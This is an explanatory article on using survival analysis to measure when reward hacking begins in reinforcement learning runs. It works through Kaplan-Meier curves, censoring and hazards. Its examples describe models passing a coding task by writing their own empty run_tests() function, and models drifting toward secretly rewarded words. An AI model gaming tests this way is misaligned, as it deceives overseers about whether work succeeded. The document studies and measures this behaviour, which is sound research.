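# Survival analysis of reward hacking onset in reinforcement learning runs

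## Reward hacking onset as a waiting time

Reward hacking occurs when a model under training earns high reward through a flaw in the scoring, without doing the task its designers intended. In some training runs the model starts exploiting the flaw within a few dozen updates, in others it starts only after several hundred, and some runs end without it, although the flaw was present from the start in all of them. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, including cases where the event had not yet happened when observation stopped. It is usually applied to patients and machine parts, but here the subject is a training run, the event is the start of hacking, and time is measured in model updates. No published study of reward hacking appears to have drawn a survival curve of onset, so the curves have to be built from step numbers that researchers reported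 for other reasons.

### A loophole in a coding task

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) set small Qwen3 language models to solve 992 programming exercises from the practice site LeetCode. Each prompt contains a problem and a sentence explaining that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution, but not the function itself. If a model writes its own `run_tests()` as part of its answer, the environment runs that version, so the model can pass every time by writing one that checks nothing.

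In reinforcement learning, which trains the models here, a model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and an update to the model's parameters makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. One scored attempt is a *rollout*, and its score is the *reward*. In this environment, code that compiles earns 0.5, and code that passes either the real tests or the model's own tests earns another 3. A wrong solution that compiles and comes with an empty `run_tests()` therefore earns 3.5, the same as a correct solution.

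A *training step* is one update of the parameters. By default, Deng and colleagues draw 16 problems for each step and sample 16 rollouts on each, 256 in all. The training algorithm compares each rollout with the other 15 on the same problem. If all 16 compile but fail, they all score 0.5 and the comparison favours none of them. If one happens to include an empty `run_tests()`, it scores 3.5 while the rest score 0.5, and the update makes the model more likely to produce rollouts like it.

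A *run* is one complete training of a model from a given starting point. A *recipe* is everything the researcher chooses before a run, including the starting model, the problems and their order, the learning rate (which scales the size of each update), and the number of rollouts. The *seed* is the number that fixes the random numbers behind whatever the recipe leaves to chance, such as which answers the model samples.

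### Onset, and why it differs between runs of one recipe

The *onset* of hacking in a run, written $T$, is the first training step at which hacking meets a stated criterion. Deng and colleagues use the first step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts are hacks. They count an answer as a hack if its own `run_tests()` passes but its code fails the real tests, or if its code is correct but its `run_tests()` would also have passed a placeholder that returns 0. A threshold lower than one half would give the same or an earlier $T$ for the same run, so an onset step means little without its criterion.

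The definition includes the word "first" because survival methods assume that each unit can have the event at most once, as the statistics chapter *Survival Analysis* explains. A run in which the share of hacks rises above one half, falls back and rises again therefore still has a single onset.

Two training runs of the same recipe will usually have different values of $T$. Much of this variation comes from chance in sampling. If the starting model writes a hack in one out of a thousand rollouts, a step of 256 rollouts contains at least one hack with probability $1 - 0.999^{256}$, or about 23%. One run may therefore produce its first hack at step 1 and another at step 10. Since a rewarded hack makes further hacks more probable, an early first hack can lead to an early onset.

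*WinDOM* (2026), a study of small models that locate items on a screen, trained one recipe under three seeds from a byte-identical starting checkpoint, so only the random numbers for the optimiser, data sampler and rollouts differed. The best models ended within 0.9 percentage points of each other on all three test sets, so final accuracy can be quite steady across seeds. The onset of reward hacking can presumably vary more, because it may depend on a few rare rollouts, whereas accuracy averages over many ordinary ones.

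Runs with the same seed can still differ. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes runs that shared a base model, a seed and a way of splitting the work across processors but did not match bit for bit. The seed controlled the data shuffling and the sampler order, but not small irregularities in GPU arithmetic. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), five repeats of one exact configuration did match bit for bit, but changing the GPU model could alter the generated text from the first training step.

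The same researchers also restored a run's complete state at step 150, kept the data order, and changed only the randomness of later rollouts. The continuations could still differ in whether the model disclosed its own failures. That behaviour is not reward hacking, so the result applies here only by analogy. But it suggests that $T$ need not be determined early, and that a run that has not hacked by step 150 may still develop in several ways.

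### Runs that stop clean

Suppose a researcher ends a run at step 400 and hacking has not met the criterion. The researcher then knows only that the waiting time to onset, $T$, is greater than 400. Statisticians call such a run *right-censored* because observation ended before the event.

Training ended at step 400 in this run before any hacking appeared, so we know only that $T > 400$. Recording $T = 400$ would be a mistake, and so would assuming the run would never hack, which is perhaps more tempting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in the language models that graded a model's answers, in eight settings. Hacking appeared in six of them. The earliest onset was at step 68, and the last two were at steps 460 and 478. If the researchers had stopped training at step 400, they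 would have counted four settings with hacking and four without.

Short runs make the problem worse. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reports no hacking in pilot runs of 768 to 3,072 steps, but the original experiment in that environment used about a million. The paper acknowledges that hacking might return with longer training. It also raises the possibility that an agent fails at everything and so never gets the chance to hack, which a count of runs without hacking would not reveal.

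Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) records a censored run correctly. The company's researchers secretly rewarded a model for using particular words and recorded the step at which each word reached half of the responses. "Tuesday" was at 47.7% and still climbing when the run ended at step 100, so they listed its step as "> 100".

Other researchers put a number in the gap. Deng and colleagues assign an unhacked run the last step of training for the purpose of evaluation. *Video2SwimFish* (2026), in which the awaited event is a simulated fish learning to swim, takes the opposite line and counts a run that never reaches the mark as infinite. Whether this matters depends on the summary. Take three runs of one recipe, two with onsets at steps 100 and 200 and one still clean at 400:

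- The median is 200 under either convention, and it is right.
- The mean is 233 if the clean run counts as 400, and infinite if it counts as infinity. All the data support is "at least 233".
- Dropping the clean run gives a mean of 150, which is the worst of these answers, because it throws away the run that lasted longest.

If two of the three runs had stayed clean, the median would also have been wrong: it would have come out as 400 or infinity, when we would know only that it was greater than 400. Survival methods avoid having to choose between these values by using each censored run only for the time it was observed.

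Survival methods assume that the reason for stopping a run is unrelated to how close the run was to hacking. *Survival Analysis* calls this *independent censoring*. A fixed limit of 400 steps for every run satisfies this assumption, but a researcher violates it by stopping runs by hand whenever the share of hacks starts to rise. The remaining runs are then less prone to hacking than the stopped ones, so a survival curve estimated from them will overstate how long runs go without hacking.

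### Survival function and hazard

The *survival function* is the probability that a run has not begun hacking by step $t$:

$$S(t) = P(T > t).$$

The survival function starts at 1 and never rises. If some runs would never hack however long training lasted, it levels off above zero, though a finite experiment may be unable to distinguish a plateau from a slow decline.

The *hazard* is the probability of onset at step $t$ among runs that have not hacked before it:

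$$h(t) = P(T = t \mid T \ge t).$$

A run is *at risk* at step $t$ if, just before that step, it is still under observation and not yet hacking. Many textbooks define the hazard as a rate in continuous time. Training steps are discrete, and *Survival prediction models* explains that the hazard in discrete time is a conditional probability between zero and one.

Each function determines the other. To be clean after step $t$, a run must have been clean after step $t-1$ and then not have had its onset at step $t$, so $S(t) = S(t-1)\,(1 - h(t))$. Applying this from the first step onwards gives

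$$S(t) = \prod_{u=1}^{t} \bigl(1 - h(u)\bigr).$$

Suppose the hazard is 0.01 at every step. After 100 steps, the share of runs that have not begun hacking is $0.99^{100} = 0.366$, or about 37%. The 1% hazards do not add up to 100% because each applies only to the runs that are left. Out of 1,000 runs, about 10 begin hacking at step 1. By step 100, about 370 are still at risk, and fewer than 4 of them begin at that step.

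The sum that misleads in this example is a useful quantity in its own right. The *cumulative hazard* is

$$\Lambda(t) = \sum_{u=1}^{t} h(u),$$

which here equals 1 after 100 steps and 2 after 200. It is plainly not a probability. When the hazard at each step is small, $S(t)$ is close to $e^{-\Lambda(t)}$, and $e^{-1}$ is 0.368 against the exact 0.366. A plot of the cumulative hazard also makes the hazard visible as a slope: a straight line means constant risk, and a line that bends upwards means that clean runs are in growing danger.

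With a constant hazard of 1% per step, a run that has stayed clean for 80 steps is as likely to start reward hacking at its next step as a run that has just begun. Real training may not behave this way, so the table below compares the constant case with two others. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Hazard per step | Runs hacked by step 100 | Median onset | Risk at step 81 for a run still clean |
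|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 throughout | 63.4% | step 69 | 1% |
| 0 up to step 80, then 0.049 | 63.4% | step 94 | 4.9% |
| 0.049 up to step 20, then 0 | 63.4% | step 14 | 0% |

The same share of runs hack by the end under each of these recipes, but the recipes differ in when hacking starts, which matters for choosing how early to stop training. Someone who has a clean run at step 80 and must decide whether to continue needs the last column, which shows how the risk changes while a run is still clean. The three entries there have very different practical implications, and neither the final share nor the median gives them directly. The hazard does, and the other two columns follow from it by the product formula. *Analyzing Response Times and Other Types of Time-to-Event Data* notes, for waiting times in psychology, that a hazard function completely describes the distribution.

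### Why the run is the unit

The number of runs limits how precisely onset can be estimated, because each run yields at most one waiting time. The dataset behind *SimHack* holds more than 19.3 million rollouts from 75,399 training steps, but these come from 325 runs spread over 33 recipes, so it contains at most 325 waiting times.

The rollouts sampled at one step all come from the same parameters, and each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced. Once a model has picked up the empty `run_tests()`, thousands of rollouts will contain it. They are very good evidence that this run has hacked, but they add almost no information about how often the recipe leads to hacking. If five of ten runs hack, the standard error on the share of runs that hack is about 16 percentage points, whether each run has a thousand rollouts or a million.

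The same reasoning limits what one can conclude from a single run per setting. Wang and colleagues report six onsets, each from a different combination of task and bias. Hacking began at different times in these runs, but the onsets don't show how much of the difference another seed would have reversed.

Repeating a run a few times gives only limited information about the waiting time. *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD* (2026) studies a related waiting time, how long an optimiser's path takes to leave a given region, and treats paths that have not left by the end of the window as censored. It estimates error by resampling whole training seeds, which are the independent units. With three seeds, however, there are only ten distinct resamples, and the paper notes that three or four seeds are too few to check the assumptions behind its intervals.

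## A survival curve worked out from ten runs

Suppose a researcher trains a model ten times with one recipe and ten different seeds, in an environment with a loophole, and plans to end every run at step 400. The criterion for onset is again half of the rollouts, and the researcher checks it at every step. (With a check only every 50 steps, each onset would lie somewhere between two checks. Statisticians call this *interval censoring* and handle it with other methods.) Here is an invented set of results, small enough to work through by hand:

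- Six runs begin hacking, at steps 60, 85, 90, 120, 150 and 210.
- One run crashes at step 130 and has not begun hacking by then.
- Three runs reach step 400 without hacking.

Until the crash at step 130, we can find the share of clean runs by counting. Four of the ten runs have begun hacking by step 120, so 60% are clean. After the crash, counting no longer works, because nobody knows whether the crashed run would have hacked. If it had done so by step 400, 3 of the 10 runs would have been clean at the end, and otherwise 4. The estimate below falls between these two shares, at 0.36.

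### The Kaplan-Meier table

The standard method comes from Kaplan and Meier (1958), in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*. Kaplan had been working on the lifetimes of vacuum tubes in undersea telephone cables, and Meier had started from a paper on the duration of cancer, as Stalpers and Kaplan (2018) recount in *Edward L. Kaplan and the Kaplan-Meier Survival Curve*. Their estimate of the survival function is

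$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{u=1}^{t}\left(1 - \frac{d_u}{n_u}\right),$$

where $n_u$ is the number of runs at risk at step $u$ and $d_u$ is the number of runs with their onset at that step. This is the earlier product formula for $S(t)$ with the ratio $d_u/n_u$ in place of the hazard. Chen (2024), in *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes*, derives the ratio as the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the value of the hazard that makes the observed data most probable when the hazard is free to differ from step to step. At a step without an onset the ratio is 0 and the factor is 1. The product has 400 factors here, but only six of them change the result.

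| Step | At risk | Onsets | Censored | Factor | $\hat S$ after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 85 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8/9 | 0.80 |
| 90 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7/8 | 0.70 |
| 120 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 6/7 | 0.60 |
| 130 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 150 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4/5 | 0.48 |
| 210 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 0.36 |
| 400 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.36 |

In the first four rows, each numerator cancels the next denominator, so the product is the share of runs still clean. The crash at step 130 does not lower the curve, since a crash is not an onset, but it does change the later factors. At step 150, five runs are at risk instead of six, so the onset there multiplies the curve by 4/5 and takes it to 0.48. If the sixth run had still been under observation and clean, the factor would have been 5/6 and the curve would have fallen to 0.50.

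The lecture notes *Estimating the Survival Function* describe an equivalent calculation, due to Efron, that makes the treatment of the crashed run easier to see. Each run starts with a weight of 0.10. When observation of a run ends before onset, the method divides its weight equally among all the runs that last longer. The crashed run's weight therefore adds 0.02 to each of the five remaining runs, raising their weights to 0.12. The curve drops by 0.12 at steps 150 and 210, and the three clean runs together weigh 0.36. In effect, the method assumes that the crashed run would have continued like the average of the runs that outlasted it.

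Onsets and censoring can fall on the same step, which is quite likely when many runs have the same step budget. In that case, Kaplan and Meier count the onset first. If another run had begun hacking exactly at step 400, the three runs that end there would still have been at risk, and the factor would have been 3/4.

The curve stops at step 400. When the longest observation is censored, Kaplan and Meier leave the estimate undefined beyond it, except that it must lie between 0 and the last estimated value, which is 0.36 here. They give the example of a sample in which half die within a day and the other half are still alive after 1,000 days. They write that one should report a survival of 0.50 at 1,000 days, not at infinity. Likewise, 0.36 is the estimated share of runs that are clean at step 400, not the share that would never hack.

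The usual estimate of the median is the first time at which the curve is at or below one half. Here that is step 150, where the curve drops from 0.60 to 0.48. Kaplan and Meier note that relabelling the time axis by any increasing function does not change the heights of the curve, so with 256 rollouts per step, the same median is 38,400 rollouts.

### How precise the curve is

The usual standard error comes from a formula that Kaplan and Meier credit to the statistician Greenwood:

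$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}\bigl[\hat S(t)\bigr] = \hat S(t)^2 \sum_{u \le t} \frac{d_u}{n_u\,(n_u - d_u)}.$$

*Estimating the Survival Function* derives the variance of the estimate by first taking its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Each estimated hazard $\hat h_u = d_u/n_u$ is a proportion out of $n_u$ runs, so its variance is about $\hat h_u(1-\hat h_u)/n_u$. A small error in $\hat h_u$ becomes an error $1/(1-\hat h_u)$ times as large in $\log(1-\hat h_u)$, so the variance of that term is $\hat h_u/\bigl(n_u(1-\hat h_u)\bigr)$, which equals $d_u/\bigl(n_u(n_u-d_u)\bigr)$. Adding the terms gives the variance of $\log \hat S(t)$, and multiplying by $\hat S(t)^2$ converts this to the variance of $\hat S(t)$.

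For the ten runs, the sum at step 400 is

$$\frac{1}{90}+\frac{1}{72}+\frac{1}{56}+\frac{1}{42}+\frac{1}{20}+\frac{1}{12} = 0.200,$$

and the standard error is $0.36\sqrt{0.200}$, or about 0.16. Two thirds of the sum come from the last two onsets, when only five and four runs were at risk. This is typical of survival curves: the right-hand end looks as solid as the rest on a plot, but it rests on the fewest runs.

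The crash reduced precision only slightly. Kaplan and Meier suggest calculating how many fully observed units would give the same variance. Here that number is $0.36 \times 0.64 / 0.0259$, or 8.9, so the ten runs give an estimate about as precise as nine runs without a crash would.

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of 0.04 to 0.68 at step 400. At step 60 the same recipe gives an upper limit of 1.09, which is impossible for a probability. The standard remedy is to compute the interval for $\log(-\log S)$, which can take any value, and transform the limits back. *Lecture 4*, another set of lecture notes, works through the algebra, and the result is

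$$\hat S(t)^{\exp(\pm 1.96\,\hat\sigma/|\log \hat S(t)|)},$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the square root of Greenwood's sum. With $\hat\sigma = 0.447$ and $\log 0.36 = -1.022$, the two exponents are 2.36 and 0.424, and the interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.65. It is an approximation that improves with the number of runs, and ten is not many. It also applies to step 400 alone, and is not a band that contains the whole curve with 95% probability.

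The median is even less certain. Statistical software usually prints confidence limits for it, and R Documentation's *Print a Short Summary of a Survival Curve* lists them as part of the standard output. A common way to find these limits is to collect every step at which the interval for $S$ contains one half. The log-log interval is already 0.47 to 0.99 at step 60, and its upper limit is still 0.65 at step 400. The 95% interval for the median therefore begins at step 60 and has no upper limit. Reporting "median onset at step 150" from these ten runs without limits would make the estimate seem much more certain than the data allow.

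### Averages that mislead

A reader of a training log might summarise the same ten runs by an average, and there are several ways to take one.

| Summary | Value | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean onset of the six hacked runs | 119 | Mean onset among runs seen to hack before observation ended |
| Mean with each censored run at its last step | 204.5 | Mean number of steps a run is watched before it hacks or stops |
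| Restricted mean to step 400 | 223 | Mean number of unhacked steps out of the first 400 |

The mean onset of the hacked runs is again the worst choice. It depends heavily on the budget, and would have been 78 if the researcher had ended all runs at step 100, or 101 at step 200. It can also move in the wrong direction. If a change to the recipe prevented the two latest onsets, at 150 and 210, and left the others unchanged, the mean would fall from 119 to 89, and the improved recipe would appear to make hacking start sooner.

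Deng and colleagues enter each censored run at its last step, which keeps all ten runs in the average. If every clean run lasts to step 400, the result is a valid average of unhacked time within 400 steps. But here one run crashed, and it enters as 130 even though it would have stayed clean for at least one more step. The figure of 204.5 therefore depends on how often the hardware fails, and a laboratory with less reliable machines would report a lower value for the same recipe.

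The *restricted mean* is the average of $\min(T, L)$ for a chosen limit $L$. It equals the area under the survival curve up to $L$, which for a limit of 400 is

$$60(1) + 25(0.9) + 5(0.8) + 30(0.7) + 30(0.6) + 60(0.48) + 190(0.36) = 222.7.$$

The restricted mean of 223 is 18 steps higher than 204.5 entirely because of the crashed run. The five runs that outlasted it have unhacked times of 150, 210, 400, 400 and 400, which average 312, and the survival curve in effect gives the crashed run that average instead of 130. With the improved recipe from the example above, the restricted mean rises from 223 to about 276, which is an improvement.

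Kaplan and Meier also give a variance for the mean, which here yields a standard error of about 46 steps, or 50 with the correction they suggest for small numbers of events. They recommend reporting survival at the limit along with the restricted mean, so that readers know how many units were still going at that point. For these runs, the restricted mean is 223 of 400 steps, with 36% still clean at the limit. For the unrestricted mean, the data again support only a lower bound.

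The same two mistakes distort the share of runs that stay clean. Dropping the crashed run leaves 3 clean runs out of 9, or 0.33, while assuming that it would have stayed clean to step 400 gives 0.40. The estimate of 0.36 lies between them. This matches an observation, which Stalpers and Kaplan trace back to Greenwood in 1926, that removing incomplete cases makes survival too low and counting them as survivors to the end makes it too high. Dropping crashed runs also treats crashes unequally, because a run that hacks at step 60 and crashes at step 130 still counts as hacked, but a run that crashes at step 130 before hacking is left out.

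These errors are small here because only one run in ten crashed. They grow when runs have very different lengths. In an example from Kaplan and Meier, 100 items are tested for two years and 1,000 similar items for only one. In the first group, 30 items survive one year and 15 survive two. In the second, 250 survive their single year. Leaving out those 250 and dividing the 15 two-year survivors by the remaining 850 items gives a two-year survival estimate of 0.018. Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives $(280/1100) \times (15/30)$, or 0.127, about seven times as high. A project with a few long training runs and many short ones would have the same structure.

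Counting incomplete cases as survivors can be just as serious an error. In 1894 the surgeon William Halsted reported on his first fifty breast cancer operations. Nineteen of the patients had died and 62% were alive, but many had been operated on only recently. Stalpers and Kaplan recalculated the figures as a Kaplan-Meier curve and found that only 41% survived more than three years. Reporting that most training runs never hacked can mislead in the same way if most of the runs were short.

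### The hazard, cumulative and in windows

The ratios $d_u/n_u$ also give an estimate of the cumulative hazard when one adds them instead of multiplying their complements:

$$\hat\Lambda(t) = \sum_{u \le t} \frac{d_u}{n_u}.$$

This is the *Nelson-Aalen estimate*. At step 400 it is $1/10 + 1/9 + 1/8 + 1/7 + 1/5 + 1/4$, or about 0.93. The corresponding survival estimate is $e^{-0.93} = 0.39$, a little above the Kaplan-Meier value of 0.36. *Lecture 4* explains that the two estimates agree when each ratio $x$ is small, because $-\log(1-x)$ is then close to $x$. With hundreds of runs at risk, every ratio is small and the difference vanishes. Here the last ratio is 1/4, while $-\log(1 - 1/4)$ is 0.29.

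The cumulative hazard reaches 0.34 at step 100 and 0.68 at step 200, then rises by only 0.25 over the last 200 steps. The hazard, shown by the slope, is about the same in the first and second 100 steps and less than half as high afterwards.

A more direct way to estimate the hazard is to cut training into windows and divide the onsets in each window by its *run-steps*, the total number of steps that runs spent at risk in that window. In the first window, seven runs contribute 100 steps each and the other three contribute 60, 85 and 90, for a total of 935 run-steps.

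| Steps | Onsets | Run-steps | Hazard per step | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 3 | 935 | 0.32% | 0.07% to 0.94% |
| 101–200 | 2 | 500 | 0.40% | 0.05% to 1.44% |
| 201–400 | 1 | 610 | 0.16% | 0.004% to 0.91% |

The estimated hazard rises by a quarter and then falls by more than half. The intervals in the last column show that the data give little support to explanations of this pattern, such as that a model needs some practice before it can find the loophole, or that the runs still clean after step 200 have settled into honest solutions. They are based on treating the number of onsets in a window as a Poisson count, the standard model for rare events, with an expected value equal to the hazard times the run-steps. Each interval contains every hazard under which a count at least as high as the observed one, and a count at least as low, would each have a probability of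 at least 2.5%. A single onset is compatible with an expected count anywhere from 0.025 to 5.57, so the upper limit is more than two hundred times the lower one.

The data are consistent with a constant hazard. The whole experiment had 6 onsets in 2,045 run-steps, or 0.29% per step, which lies well inside all three intervals. At that rate, the expected numbers of onsets in the three windows are 2.7, 1.5 and 1.8, and the invented data have 3, 2 and 1. But a hazard that triples after step 100 would also fit inside the intervals. Six onsets are too few to distinguish between such shapes, and formal tests of hazard shape need many more.

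The rise between the first two windows is also doubtful because the cumulative hazard hardly shows it, growing by 0.336 in the first hundred steps and by 0.343 in the second. The windowed estimate divides by the average number of runs at risk in the window, while the Nelson-Aalen estimate divides by the number at risk at each onset. Over steps 101 to 200, an average of 5 runs were at risk, but 7 were at risk at the first of the two onsets.

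The window edges matter even more. If the researcher cuts at steps 80 and 160 instead, the windows contain 1, 4 and 1 onsets in 780, 495 and 770 run-steps. The estimated hazards are then 0.13%, 0.81% and 0.13%, which is a sixfold peak in the middle of training from the same ten runs. But the exact interval for the middle window is 0.22% to 2.07%, which still includes the constant value of 0.29%. Anyone who chooses the edges after looking at the onsets can produce such a peak from almost any small sample, so researchers should choose the edges before training starts.

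### Why a run stopped

Everything so far assumes independent censoring, which *Survival Analysis* formally defines to mean that the hazard among units still at risk is always what it would have been without censoring. Kaplan and Meier write in their abstract that this assumption "deserves careful scrutiny" in practice.

The runs that remain after a hardware crash are usually still a fair sample, because a failing GPU has nothing to do with what the model is writing. But a crash could be related to the onset of hacking if it happened because long answers used up the machine's memory, and long answers go together with hacking in that environment. With only one crashed run, the researcher can bound the error by trying both extremes. If the run would have hacked right after step 130, the share of clean runs at step 400 is 0.30, and if it would have stayed clean, the share is 0.40. The estimate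 of 0.36 is therefore off by at most about 0.06 for these ten runs.

Suppose instead that the run did not crash, and the researcher stopped it at step 130 because 40% of its outputs were hacks and the share was climbing. Hacks would probably have reached half of its outputs, the criterion for onset, within a few steps. The Kaplan-Meier estimate treats the run as if it had the same chance of hacking later as the five runs that continued, three of which were clean to the end. If the researcher also stops the other two shortly before they would have begun hacking, at steps 150 and 210, the curve stays at 0.60 from step 120 onwards. Without any intervention, 7 of the 10 runs would have hacked, and the true proportion still clean at the end would have been 0.30.

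The step numbers alone cannot show whether the stops were independent of onset. Kaplan and Meier point out that a model with independent losses can always reproduce data that give only each unit's time and whether it ended in the event or in a loss. The reason for each stop has to come from another source, such as the training log. If the log shows that the researcher stopped runs at a fixed share of hacks, say 30%, the researcher can define onset as reaching that share, and each of those stops then becomes an observed event. Where the reasons were vaguer, Kaplan and Meier suggest looking for an additional variable that accounts for the stops and estimating separate curves within groups that are alike in that variable. For training runs, answer length might serve, though dividing ten runs would leave few in each group.

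Extending runs selectively causes a similar problem at the other end of the curve. Suppose that at step 400 the researcher has money to continue only one of the three clean runs, picks the one whose reward is still rising, and sees it begin hacking at step 500. It is the only run at risk at that step, so the factor is 0 and the estimated survival falls from 0.36 to 0. If all three runs had continued and the other two had stayed clean, the factor would have been 2/3 and the estimate 0.24. The method assumes that the extended run is representative of all three, but a reward that is still rising may be a sign of an approaching hack. Choosing the run with the cleanest outputs would probably have made the estimate too high instead. In both cases the curve is still valid up to step 400, and it is safest to end it there.

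Censoring can also become informative without anyone making a decision about a particular run. Kaplan and Meier describe a study of survival after an operation in which the surgical technique changed five years before the analysis, so only patients with less than five years of follow-up had the new technique. The same problem would arise in machine learning if a team fixed a bug in its scoring code halfway through a project and then made the later runs shorter to meet a deadline. The early part of the curve would mix both versions of the code, and the late part would come from the old version alone. If the planned length of every run is on record, one can check for this by grouping the runs by planned length and comparing the curves over the steps they share.

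## Hidden keywords and the wait for a rare exploit

Training cannot reinforce a hack that the model never produces, so rare exploits should take longer to catch on than common ones. In Prime Intellect's experiment with secretly rewarded words, rarer words did generally take longer. The researchers concluded that an early "search" phase takes up most of the wait for the rarest words, but a calculation from their own numbers suggests that the search was short and that most of the wait was slow growth after the first examples.

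### Six words in a forest story

The researchers asked Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, to write a story about an ancient forest. In each run they secretly rewarded one word. The reward for a rollout was

$$(1-w)\cdot\text{visible} + w\cdot\text{hidden},$$

where the visible part scores the task in the prompt, the hidden part is 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and $w$ is a fixed weight. Every run lasted 100 steps with a batch size of 128, which, according to Prime Intellect's *End-to-End Training Run*, a guide to the company's training service, means 128 rollouts per batch.

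| Rewarded word | Baseline frequency | Steps until half of responses contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | > 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

The Tuesday run is the right-censored one from the opening section. In the Whisper run, the model already used the word in most stories before training, so the run was never at risk and cannot contribute to any estimate of the hazard.

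A Kaplan-Meier curve of the other five runs would not describe any single recipe, because each word makes a different reward and therefore a different recipe. The curve would fall at steps 11, 18, 44 and 45 and then stay at 0.2 until step 100. Its shape would also depend on the choice of words, which the researchers picked by trial and error to range from natural to unnatural in a forest story. If they had chosen more words like "Tuesday", the curve would have been higher.

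Prime Intellect describes a separate experiment for each word and mentions no repeats, so each row is probably from a single run and does not show how much the result varies between seeds.

### How long the search takes

The wait for onset has two parts. *Discovery* is the first time the model produces the exploit in training and receives a reward for it. *Amplification* is the exploit's later growth from rare to common.

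Suppose each of $N$ rollouts in a step contains the exploit with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that none of them contains it is $(1-p)^N$, so the hazard of discovery is

$$h = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

As long as $p$ stays the same, this hazard is constant and the average wait is $1/h$ steps. For "Tuesday", with $p = 0.0016$ and $N = 128$, the hazard is about 0.18, so the first rewarded "Tuesday" should come after five or six steps on average, and within 15 steps in 95% of runs. The average wait is about three steps for "Copper", two for "Ocean" and one for "Midnight". For the four keywords, these steps are only a small part of the full waits, which are more than 100, 45, 44 and 18 steps respectively.

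Prime Intellect argues for a long search because the relation between baseline and waiting time changes at about 1%. Above that level, each doubling of the baseline shortens the wait by three to five steps. Below it, the researchers say, the relation flattens. But the flat part consists of only two words, "Copper" and "Ocean", whose waiting times differ by one step. The relation does not look flat when these words are compared with others. "Tuesday" is half as frequent as "Copper" and took at least 56 steps longer, while "Midnight" is about three times as frequent as "Ocean" and took 26 fewer steps.

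The baselines are uncertain, though. Prime Intellect does not give the sample size, but all six percentages match whole numbers of responses out of 640 (535, 50, 10, 3, 2 and 1), and no smaller total fits. 640 is also five batches of 128. If the sample was 640, the baseline for "Tuesday" comes from a single occurrence (or from two, if the sample was 1,280). One occurrence in 640 is compatible with a true frequency anywhere from 0.004% to 0.87%.

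This leaves some room for a long search in the Tuesday run. If the true baseline were 0.02%, the average search would take 40 steps, and the word's frequency would then need to grow about as fast as that of "Copper" and "Ocean" to reach 47.7% by step 100. At that baseline, a sample of 640 would contain at least one "Tuesday" about 12% of the time, which is unlikely but plausible. A long search is a much less plausible explanation for "Ocean". For the expected search to take half of the run's 44 steps, the true baseline would have to be below 0.04%, and fewer than 1 in 500 samples would then contain the word three or more times.

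The formula also assumes that every rollout is equally likely to contain the exploit. This is reasonable for a single story prompt, but less so for coding, where a hack may come up only on certain problems. In the opening section's example, an exploit with a frequency of 0.1% had a 23% chance of appearing in a step of 256 rollouts. If the exploit instead appears in 50% of rollouts on one problem in 500 and never on the rest, its average frequency is still 0.1%, but a step with 16 rollouts on each of 16 randomly chosen problems has only a 3% chance of containing it. To predict discovery, a researcher therefore needs to know how the exploit is spread across problems as well as its average frequency.

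### Slow growth after the first occurrence

A simple model of amplification starts from a rollout's *advantage*, which determines how strongly an update favours that rollout. Prime Intellect's documentation page *bring your own algorithms* gives the default advantage as the reward minus the average reward for the same prompt. Two rollouts that differ only in the secret word therefore differ in advantage by $w$, whatever the average is.

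Now suppose that each update multiplies the probability of a response by the exponential of its advantage, divided by a constant $\beta$, and then rescales all probabilities so that they add up to 1. The rescaling cancels when one divides the probability of using the word by the probability of not using it. The odds $p/(1-p)$ therefore grow by the same factor $e^r$ at every step, with $r = w/\beta$. In terms of the log-odds, $\mathrm{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, this means

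$$\mathrm{logit}(p_t) = \mathrm{logit}(p_0) + rt.$$

$p_t$ follows an S-shaped *logistic* curve. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses updates of this exponential form to study how a model's success rate changes, and also finds that learning is additive in the log-odds. A related result in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) requires a starting probability above zero, because multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero.

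Half of the responses contain the exploit when the log-odds reach zero, so the wait is

$$t_{50} = \frac{-\mathrm{logit}(p_0)}{r}.$$

For "Copper", the starting odds are 2 to 638, and their logarithm is −5.77. To reach zero in 45 steps, the log odds must grow by $r = 0.128$ per step, which raises the odds by about 14% each step. The rate is nearly the same for "Ocean" (0.122), higher for "Midnight" (0.230) and "Forgotten" (0.224), and only 0.064 for "Tuesday". At 0.064 per step, the Tuesday run would have crossed one half at step 102, just after the researchers stopped it.

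The words' growth rates differ by a factor of more than three, so their baselines alone don't determine their waits. One possible reason for the difference is that some words are harder to fit into the story. Prime Intellect found that rewarding "Tuesday" changed the frequency of nine other tracked words by more than 5 percentage points. "Iron", for instance, rose by 20 points as the model moved from fairy tales towards adventure stories. Rewarding "Copper" changed almost nothing else, because a copper key or copper-coloured leaves fit into an ordinary forest story.

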